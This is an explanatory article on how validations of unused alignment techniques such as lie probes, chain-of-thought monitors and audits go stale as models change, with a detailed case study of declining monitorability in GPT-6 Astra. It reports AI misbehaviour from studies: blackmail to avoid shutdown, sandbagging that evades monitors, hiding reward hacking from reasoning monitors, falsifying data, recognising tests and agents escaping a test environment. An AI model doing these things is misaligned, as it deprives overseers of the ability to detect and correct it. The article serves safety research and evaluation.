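# Keeping unused alignment techniques valid as AI models change

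## What is a stockpiled alignment technique, and what does it mean for it to be valid?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, or for finding out whether a given system does. Researchers have produced many such techniques, and AI companies use only some of them. A stockpiled technique is one that someone has developed and tested but no developer currently uses. It is kept in the hope that developers will want it later, most likely after an accident or a scare. "Stockpiled" is not an established term, and people in the field use looser phrases. For example, the forum post *Current AI safety techniques?* asks about the "current bag of tricks" and about which research is "ready to go".

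It is hard to judge whether a technique is ready, because companies keep replacing their models and a test on one model is, strictly, evidence only about that model. What can change between the test and the emergency depends on how developers build a model and which part of it the technique acts on.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights (or parameters) set those strengths. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time whenever the network's output misses its target. The arrangement of layers and connections is the model's architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the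 most important parts of the input.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. Activations depend on the input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward comes either from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Many recent models also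 learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are run. Two successive models can therefore share an architecture but behave quite differently. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so one product name may refer to several sets of weights.

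### Four kinds of technique

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for very capable AI, describes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model to have the right goals, then try to limit the harm it could do if that training failed. Training methods belong to the first line. One of them, amplified oversight, has copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can reward good answers they could not have assessed alone. Other training methods act much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the base model's training data.

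Monitors that read text belong to the second line of defence. A classifier or another language model checks what the model writes, sometimes including its chain of thought, and flags anything suspicious. Shah and colleagues favour a hierarchy in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes only the worrying or unclear cases to one that uses more.

A third family reads activations instead of text. Its simplest member is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. To make a lie-detecting probe, they collect replies from the model, label each as honest or a lie, record the activations behind it, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then score it on replies that they held back from the fitting. In the linear version the probe computes

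s = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations at some layer, w a list of learned weights of the same length, and b a constant. The user picks a threshold, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes for one such design, and treats a reply as deceptive when its score passes it.

Finally, audits investigate a whole model, often with outsiders doing the work, and may use all of these tools. How much an auditor can find depends heavily on access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Researchers practice auditing on "model organisms", which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

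### Why useful techniques go unused

The obvious reason for leaving a technique unused is what people in the field call a "safety tax", which *Alignment Pretraining* measures by how complicated the technique is to implement and how much general capability the model loses. The capability loss is sometimes smaller than developers fear. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats it as something to measure case by case rather than assume. Developers may therefore leave a technique unused because of a loss that nobody has measured.

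How much an alignment technique disrupts other people's work may matter more than how much compute it uses or how much it lowers benchmark scores. *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay, imagines a company where ten employees worry about misalignment and most of their colleagues do not. The ten get perhaps 3% of the compute budget, and management reverses any measure that makes someone else's job harder. Commenters thought even this was too optimistic. One put the likely share closer to 0.3% and argued that almost any useful measure would disrupt someone's workflow.

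The essay's imaginary company also sees little need for the techniques, and outside pressure could change that. But Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will adopt whatever satisfies them, which may have little to do with what reduces risk. If so, companies will adopt techniques that are easy to explain and verify after a scare, and a clear record of what each technique has been shown to do becomes more valuable.

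The case for keeping techniques ready anyway rests on timing. *The AI Safety community*, a forum essay, borrows from the political scientist John Kingdon the idea that policy changes when a felt problem, a credible proposal and political support coincide. A scare supplies only the problem, so someone has to have prepared the proposal beforehand. Shah and colleagues reach a similar position from the engineering side. Because very capable AI might arrive by 2030, they want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers could put in place quickly. A varied stock is also useful because every technique fails under some conditions, as Dung and Mai (2025) stress in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, and the usual remedy is to layer several. Elmore (2025) disputes the premise of the timing argument in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, where she regards the hope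 that smaller disasters will bring easy support as a fantasy. Her objection concerns demand for the techniques and doesn't address whether they would work.

### A validation is a claim with five slots

Suppose that someone does come asking. The technique has a good test result, perhaps two years old, on a model that its developer has since retired. What the result is worth depends on the conclusion one wants to draw from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take this view of machine-learning scores generally, adapting it from the theory of psychological testing: validity belongs to an inference from a score, and not to the test that produced the score. They write the structure as

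M(F) ∧ A → I.

Here M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, A is the set of additional assumptions, and I is the inference. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can invalidate the inference even if the others are sound. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same approach to law and calls for evidence of validity for the specific claim and use at issue.

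A validation of an alignment technique is evidence for a claim of the form "technique T, used on model M against behaviour B, scores at least p on measure m", where p is the pass mark. The description of B includes the circumstances of the test, such as the prompts and the language. This five-part form is a convenient simplification, not a standard of the field.

In a hypothetical case, researchers fit a linear probe to model A to detect lies. They test it on 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest replies that they did not use for fitting. The probe flags 900 of the lies (90% recall) and 10 of the honest replies (a 1% false-alarm rate). It passes, because the researchers had decided beforehand to require at least 85% recall with at most 1% false alarms.

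Even if every slot stays the same, generalizing from these 2,000 replies to future ones needs justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the thing being tested, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The third is easy to check here. With 1,000 lies, the margin of error on the recall is about two percentage points either way. With 50, it would be about eight, and the true recall could easily be below the pass mark.

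When the company replaces model A with model B, the claim "this probe catches at least 85% of B's lies" may well be true, but nobody has tested it. Probe accuracy can differ greatly between models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception probes were no better than chance on small models of 1.5 billion parameters but more than 90% accurate on some larger reasoning models.

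A change of technique can be harder to notice. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests four probe designs, including a linear probe and one that uses a small two-layer network instead. An engineer might record both as a "lie probe", but if the first passes a test, that is no evidence about the second. The same is true when someone moves a probe to another layer or changes its threshold.

Careless substitutions are most common in the behaviour slot, where lying is easily confused with deception. A car dealer who truthfully praises the new paint to distract from a cracked engine deceives without lying, and an actor says false things without deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines eight existing probes, observes that developers often present detectors as detecting deception when they have in effect trained them to detect lies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized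 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the general hazard under the heading of construct validity: a narrow proxy that is easy to score replaces the quality people care about. In the invented case, the 90% figure applies only to lies like those in the test set.

The same probe can do very well on one measure and poorly on another. Someone who has to review the alarms wants to know what share of them are real. In the test, where half of the replies were lies, 900 of the 910 alarms were real, or 99%. But if only one reply in 1,000 is a lie in ordinary use, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies and 99,900 honest replies. The probe flags 90 of the lies and 999 of the honest replies, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

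A company with heavy traffic might set a stricter pass mark, tolerating false alarms on only 0.1% of honest replies. It would have to raise the threshold, which would probably lower recall, and the published result does not show by how much. Unlike in the other cases, the old data could sometimes show whether the probe meets the new pass mark. If the company kept the 1% limit but required 95% recall, the test would already show that the probe falls short.

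With that exception, changing a slot leaves the new claim unsupported but not refuted. In the notation above, M(F) still stands, since the probe did catch 900 of model A's 1,000 lies. Assumption A, which would extend the result to model B, lacks evidence, and without it neither I nor its opposite follows. People who confuse unsupported claims with refuted ones will either discard techniques that still work or rely on ones that have stopped working.

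### Storing an artefact, a recipe or a finding

A stockpile can contain an artefact, which is a finished object such as a trained probe; a recipe, which is the procedure for making one; or a finding, which is the general claim that the original work supported. The work a later user has to do when the model changes depends on which of these the stockpile contains. The table gives examples for each kind of technique.

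| Technique | Artefact | Recipe | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-detecting probe | Learned weights and a threshold | Choice of layers, labelled replies, fitting procedure | Lies leave a readable trace in activations |
| Monitor that reads text | A monitor model with its instructions and threshold | How to write the instructions and set the threshold | Written reasoning gives harmful plans away |
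| Training method | The fine-tuned model | Data, objective, and stage at which to apply them | This training reduces the behaviour |
| Audit | Scripts and ready-made model organisms | Steps of the investigation and the access it needs | Auditors with this access find hidden objectives |

An artefact should take the least work because it can be reused as is, but it is also tied most closely to its model. Each linear probe in *Telling FIBS*, for example, is a list of weights, one for each of the model's activations at a particular layer. If model A has 5,000 activations at that layer and model B has 8,000, a probe built for A cannot run on B. Equal numbers of activations are in a way worse, because the probe then runs and produces a score even if the 17th activation means something different in B. Reusing an artefact therefore still requires a new test, though a short one.

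The recipe in the same paper transfers better to new models. It specifies layers by relative depth, at six points between 30% and 90% of the way through the network, so the shallowest is layer 12 in a 40-layer model and layer 24 in an 80-layer one. The user refits the probe on the new model and then tests it. In their lie-detection experiments on four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, Goyal and colleagues used between 100 and 3,000 queries per model and probes of at most 30,000 parameters, which is very small by the field's standards. Labelled lies can be hard to collect if the new model has to produce them itself. Some recipes avoid this problem. One probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* learns from prewritten true and false statements that the researchers present as the model's own words, and the same statements work with any model that accepts such a text.

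Access is the harder requirement to meet. Refitting a probe takes the new model's activations, and companies are reluctant to let outsiders see them. When OpenAI's agents recently escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could not even query the main model involved. They therefore could not have used a recipe that depends on activations.

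A finding needs a new experiment to check whether its general claim holds for the new model. A finding that claims less may be more likely to hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures for testing image classifiers. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the classifiers scored roughly 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. By analogy, "method X beats method Y" may be safer to store than "method X removes 90% of lies", though rankings of alignment techniques may not be as stable as rankings of image classifiers.

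The experiment may need a new test as well as a new model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports post-training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, and also reports that its benchmarks need adjusting for each model because the tasks become too easy for more capable ones. The study did not test whether the improvements last after a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

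## How does a validation go out of date?

Validating a technique on an old model is not enough to show that it works on a new one. Whether it still works depends on what changed. The table groups the possible changes into six kinds, and a new model can involve several at once. The grouping is for convenience and is not an established classification.

| What has changed | What a user sees on the new model | What would reveal the problem |
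|---|---|---|
| 1. The artefact no longer fits the model | An error message, or wrong scores that look normal | The error, or a test on freshly labelled examples |
| 2. The model no longer produces what the technique reads | No alarms | A look at the input |
| 3. The model can now do something the technique assumed it could not | Normal results | A separate measurement of that ability |
| 4. A new training recipe weakens or reverses the effect | Nothing, until someone repeats the experiment | A comparison with and without the technique |
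| 5. The test no longer measures what it did | The same score, or a better one | A different test of the same behaviour |
| 6. The behaviour that matters has changed | The old score, which is still correct | An incident, or a search for new kinds of misbehaviour |

Some of these failures break the code, so the user notices them, but others are easy to miss because everything runs and the score still looks good.

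### Artefacts that no longer fit and inputs that disappear

When a probe crashes because the new model has a different number of activations, its owner learns at once that it needs refitting. The software that researchers use to read activations can fail just as visibly, or it can fail without any warning. Earlier versions of TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading activations, contained a rewritten copy of every architecture they supported. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, recalls that support lagged behind new models and that any difference from the original code was "a latent source of bugs". Users would notice a missing model but might not notice a faulty copy. Version 3.0 wraps the original code instead, which removes much of the risk. However, its new loader doesn't adjust the weights by default as the old one did, so someone who moves a stored probe to it and forgets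 the compatibility setting may feed the probe different numbers from the same model.

Probes can also go out of date when the architecture stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two small open models, froze them, and measured their AUC again after twelve kinds of routine update. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Because the layers and tokens still lined up, these drops would not have triggered an error message.

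The AUC can make such a loss look smaller than it is in practice. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUC loss across all updates was 0.024, but with false alarms held at 1%, their median recall fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the probes on the updated models. The information was usually still in the activations, but in a slightly different direction from the one the old probes used. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar damage. Ordinary probes lost 8.1 points after one model was fine-tuned on just 256 examples. Probes that use an activation's similarity to those of a fixed set of reference examples lost 1.2 points or less on average. All these updates were light changes to an existing model, and a new generation changes far more.

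A technique can also fail because the model stops producing what the technique reads. Chain-of-thought monitors are the most exposed. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* warns that some architecture changes could greatly reduce how much reasoning people can read. But a change in a default setting can be enough to stop a particular monitor from working. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the release notes for one of the company's models, describes one change that causes an error and another that doesn't. Developers could switch off the previous model's thinking, but the same request now returns an error, so a stored test that compares answers with and without thinking would stop immediately. The notes that the model writes between tool calls now come back empty by default, but the request still succeeds. Anthropic warns about applications that show this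 text to their users. A stored monitor that reads it would have the same problem, because it would receive blank text and raise no alarms.

### New abilities and new training

Some techniques work only while the model lacks certain abilities. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring depends on harmful plans being too hard for the model to carry out without written reasoning, and on the model being unable to easily disguise what it writes.

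Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how quickly the first assumption is weakening. It estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any intermediate steps. According to the summary published by MATS, a research training programme, this length has doubled roughly every year for six years and exceeded three minutes with GPT-5.5. At that rate, a monitor validated two years ago would now be checking models that can do tasks about four times as long without leaving any reasoning to read. The median forecast is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, with wide uncertainty.

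Three minutes is not much time to plan complicated sabotage. Redwood Research also attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so models still do their hardest work in text. The assumption probably holds for complex plans today, but no one could tell from the monitor's own results when it stops holding. The second assumption is less well understood. OpenAI finds that current reasoning models are poor at controlling their chains of thought, but it does not know why, or whether this will last. It therefore treats tests of that control as an early warning.

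A change in training can undo a technique even if the model's abilities stay the same. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately produced a small model that behaved safely until someone trained it further on harmless data. A single update made it unsafe, and its safety scores were still well below their original level after hundreds of updates. The paper concludes that tests of a model's outputs cannot guarantee how it will behave after an update. Developers do not normally train models to be fragile, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. For ordinary releases, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models and found that safety improved in some ways and worsened in others after updates.

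The new training data may also describe the technique. Papers and forum posts about a monitor or an audit can end up in later models' pretraining data, and a model might use that knowledge to recognise the test or avoid detection. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) could rule this out for the fictional ethical dilemmas they used as tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, because their models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios. That may not hold for models pretrained later. This complicates stockpiling techniques, because other people can find a technique years later only if its inventors publish it, and publication also makes it available for training later models.

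We don't know how much a published description affects a model trained on it. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about AI behaving well, including fictional stories. But they generated a large dataset for this purpose, and a few papers among trillions of words presumably have less influence.

### Tests and targets that move

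Sometimes the technique still works but the test no longer does. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like those in their test, and reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 3%, or to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. This kind of training did not improve the results of separate automated audits. If a developer has trained a new model on scenarios like those in a stored test, the model will pass with or without the stockpiled technique, so the technique will look unnecessary. Better models can also pass without such training. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) is an audit of whether Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. One category reached a perfect score before any intervention, so no intervention could show a benefit.

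Changes to the service around a model can distort a test too. Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, while its predecessor used high, so a stored test that doesn't specify the effort level would compare the two models under different conditions. The new model also adds a safety filter for biology. When a filter declines a request, the reply carries a refusal label but has a success status code. A script that ignores the label could credit the model's training with good behaviour that came from the filter.

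Even a working technique with a sound test can become irrelevant when people start using models differently. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its safety training consisted of chat conversations. Kutasov and colleagues call this "previously sufficient" for models used mostly for chat, but it was not sufficient once models could act through tools. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Rerunning the old chat tests might not have revealed the problem. After Anthropic made substantial progress on those scenarios, it described a broader search through simulated deployments that again found concerning behaviour.

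A result that fades on newer models may have been weak from the start rather than gone out of date. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) first found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety across 21 models, which suggests that more capable models are less safe. Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and among 2026 models alone it was +0.07. The original trend may not have been real, because the 95% interval around the first figure ran from −0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero.

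### Why silent failures are worse for an unused technique

A loud failure wastes time, which may be scarce in an emergency, but nobody relies on a program that will not run. A silent failure can lead a developer to keep using a dangerous model.

Suppose the lie-detecting probe from the earlier example is in daily use, and an update reduces its recall from 90% to 60% while its false alarm rate stays at 1%. In 100,000 replies containing 100 lies, the number of alarms falls from 1,089 to 1,059, a 3% dip that nobody would notice. But the employees who review the alarms would now confirm 60 lies instead of 90, and some of the missed lies would come to light in other ways, so the company would have a chance to discover the problem. A stockpiled probe produces no alarms to review, and the first people to run it on the new model may do so after an accident, when they badly want it to work and have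 little time to collect fresh examples of lies.

Duan recommends that fine-tuning a model should trigger re-validation of its monitors by default. This is sensible, but it only works if someone is responsible for the monitor and hears about the update. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar limitation. Developers who sign it agree to re-evaluate their most advanced models at trigger points such as a date or a stage of training. They also recognise the importance of continuously checking the safeguards they have implemented. A technique that no developer has implemented appears to fall outside both provisions, so nobody has a duty to retest it when a new model is released.

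### If the first dangerous AI is not a language model

The most drastic change would be a move away from language models altogether. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Tim Hua asks whether today's alignment research would still help if the first AI capable of taking over were a different kind of system. His examples include AIs that gain most of their abilities by updating a memory bank instead of their weights, and hybrids that rely partly on symbolic reasoning. He assumes that these systems are at least as powerful as current models but not vastly superhuman, and that people can train them to do specific things.

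Hua was surprised by how much seemed to transfer. He expects black-box tests, which look only at what a system does, to run without modification. He expects sparse decomposition to carry over in part. This method breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of them active at a time, and interprets each by the contexts that activate it. His reasons also apply to AIs that aren't language models: no general AI needs all of its knowledge for one task, a few active components are easier to study than thousands, and different AIs may learn similar representations of the same world. He has no comparable argument for steering, which changes behaviour by altering activations.

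Researchers could also repeat many experiments on the new system. For example, they could train it to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it, or give it tasks on which it can cheat and observe what else it learns. Chain-of-thought research would transfer poorly, since the new system may have no visible reasoning to study. Hua adds that well-aligned language models could provide an indirect benefit by helping people build and monitor their successors.

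His own main counterpoint is that a different kind of AI may generalise from its training differently. A personality test that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new system. A flaw that researchers train into it might bear little resemblance to one that arises naturally. In either case, researchers could repeat an old experiment perfectly and learn less from it than before. He thinks it is hard to know in advance how likely this is.

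The counterpoint makes his point about black-box tests much less reassuring. A test that runs without modification has only avoided an obvious failure. The user would still have to show that its score predicts how the new system behaves elsewhere, which is new research. Hua's case is therefore stronger for storing recipes and experimental designs than for relying on old results. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) offers reasons for both scepticism and optimism, and is less hopeful than an OpenAI employee who had taken one result on language models as strong evidence that alignment is solvable. The change may also be more gradual than either essay's question implies. Developers can add new kinds of layer to a language model and slowly remove the old ones, which would leave no obvious moment to retest everything.

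## How did the case for monitoring written reasoning change from 2025 to 2026?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is the best-documented case of an alignment result going out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor through the text they write while reasoning. Less than nine months later, it reported that its newest model was substantially harder to monitor this way. OpenAI was using the method every day, so it had tests, people to run them and a reason to rerun them at each release, all of which a stockpiled technique usually lacks.

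### Why researchers expected trouble

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to monitor another, o3-mini, for reward hacking during programming tasks. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Monitoring could be far more effective when GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning than when it read only actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

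*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explained why monitoring written reasoning works and why it might stop working. It gave two reasons why a model's reasoning might reveal its plans. The first is necessity. Information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down thoughts even when they don't need to.

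Necessity and propensity can fail separately, and the paper listed several ways this could happen. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers however the model reaches them, so with enough training, the reasoning might drift away from readable English. Scoring the reasoning itself could teach a model to make its reasoning look good. Even scoring only the final answers might have some of this effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

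Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. They also wanted developers to act on the results, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a similar request in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called monitorability "a fragile capability".

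### The reassuring results

The first large set of measurements was encouraging. In 13 evaluations for OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers gave a monitor some record of what a model had done, asked it a question about the model's behaviour, and compared its answer with the truth. The score is essentially the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

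Most models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading actions and outputs alone, and longer reasoning revealed more. Monitorability was very low, however, on one test of sycophancy.

OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning reduced monitorability. In two of its largest training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The researchers noted that they had only these two examples and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

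In a separate, less encouraging experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computation needed to use the small model this way a "monitorability tax". A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen where nobody can read it. The researchers trained each size only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

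In March 2026 OpenAI added CoT-Control, a test of controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the contents of its chain of thought. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark question with an instruction such as "reason only in lowercase letters." A low score supports the case for monitoring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise a plan in its reasoning either.

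Scores were low. They rose with model size but fell with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Developers were putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning, so the trend seemed to favour monitoring.

The conclusion that reasoning models control their reasoning poorly was too broad even before the next generation arrived, because Google's models were an exception. Cheng (2026) noted in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, scored higher than OpenAI's.

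### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones. The increase appeared in all three question sets and for all eight types of instruction.

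The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests before the release. The table combines some of its results with OpenAI's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about reasoning followed, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% | UK AISI |
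| Length of maths problems solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that reads only the reasoning, after an instruction to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | OpenAI |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 | OpenAI |

Both controllability tests showed a large increase, but Sol scored 16.1% on one and 48% on the other. A stored controllability figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

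The most surprising result is for maths without written reasoning, which rose by a factor of 8.6 from Sol to the next model, Astra. At the rate Redwood Research had estimated, a rise that large would take about three years, and Astra's figure already exceeds Redwood's median forecast for 2030. The comparison with Redwood's estimates is rough because the two groups used different tasks. UK AISI also warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, but even a third of Astra's measured figure would be nearly three times Sol's.

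OpenAI tested monitoring under two kinds of conditions. In the first, it did nothing to encourage evasion. A monitor that read only the reasoning still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Much of it closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it remained in two of the test environments. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI thought part of this improvement was not meaningful. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

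The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's. Someone who moved a stored monitor to Astra might recover part of the loss by making the model reason for longer, but the extra compute would be another form of the monitorability tax.

In the second kind of test, OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor. The fall from nearly 100% to under 11% in the table comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The models had to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some of the answers counted as deliberate failures may be ordinary mistakes, which makes the figure harder to interpret. On a set of programming tasks, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

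Part of that weakness predates Astra. OpenAI also tested the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice. On the multiple-choice test, this layer caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures, whether or not OpenAI had told the models to evade it. A developer who only compared the two models would have found no decline, because the layer already missed almost all of the earlier model's failures.

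Monitors did much better when misbehaviour required visible actions or long reasoning. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught almost all of the sabotage. When OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve hard maths problems during other work, a similar monitor detected every successful attempt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that it has to write down. Models therefore still have to reason where a monitor can see it on hard tasks, but fewer tasks are now hard enough to require written reasoning.

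### Better aligned, but harder to check

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and less likely to break security and safety restrictions (*Safety overview*, 2026). In a simulation, OpenAI replayed tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, using each model in turn, and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious violations than Sol.

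Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. Worse detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to detect a serious violation by Astra as one by Sol (34/73 = 47%). That seems unlikely for violations such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, which show up in the model's actions. OpenAI's claim is therefore fairly convincing for conspicuous misbehaviour, but weaker for subtle kinds such as deliberately poor research.

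Another complication is that Astra recognises tests more often. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave it a simulated research task in which Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The 41.1% figure counts only what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and a model that writes less may recognise more tests than such a figure shows.

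The release started a public argument. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, had warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. She added that the EU's code of practice requires developers to send the EU's AI Office the kind of report that the position paper had requested. A day later Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and acknowledged that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning.

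### Competing explanations

OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who had joined OpenAI by then, said the cause was a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture changes and direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI reported that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without written reasoning. This fits its explanation but does not show that one caused the other.

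The main rival explanation is recurrent depth, in which a model applies the same layers several times for each token. After the release, The Information reported that Astra uses this method. It would let the model do more work before writing anything, so it could plausibly weaken monitoring. Outside critics added that the drop was too large to continue earlier trends in capability.

Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth is roughly the number of computation steps a model can perform in sequence for each token. If he is right, depth alone seems unlikely to have caused an 8.6-fold jump, although nobody knows exactly how the two are related. GPT-4 is also an odd baseline, since it dates from 2023. A comparison with Sol would be more useful, because monitorability fell from Sol to Astra.

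The system card's denial is narrower than Korbak's. OpenAI says there that it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in controllability. This leaves open whether architecture contributed to the ability to work without written reasoning, which one would expect recurrent depth to improve.

Some commentators suspect the training data, which now contains many discussions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. If they are right, writing publicly about the technique has weakened it, but nobody has shown that this explains Astra.

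Of the possible causes, direct pressure on the reasoning has the clearest experimental evidence, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it played no significant part in Astra's case. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the main results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Talk of hacking fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

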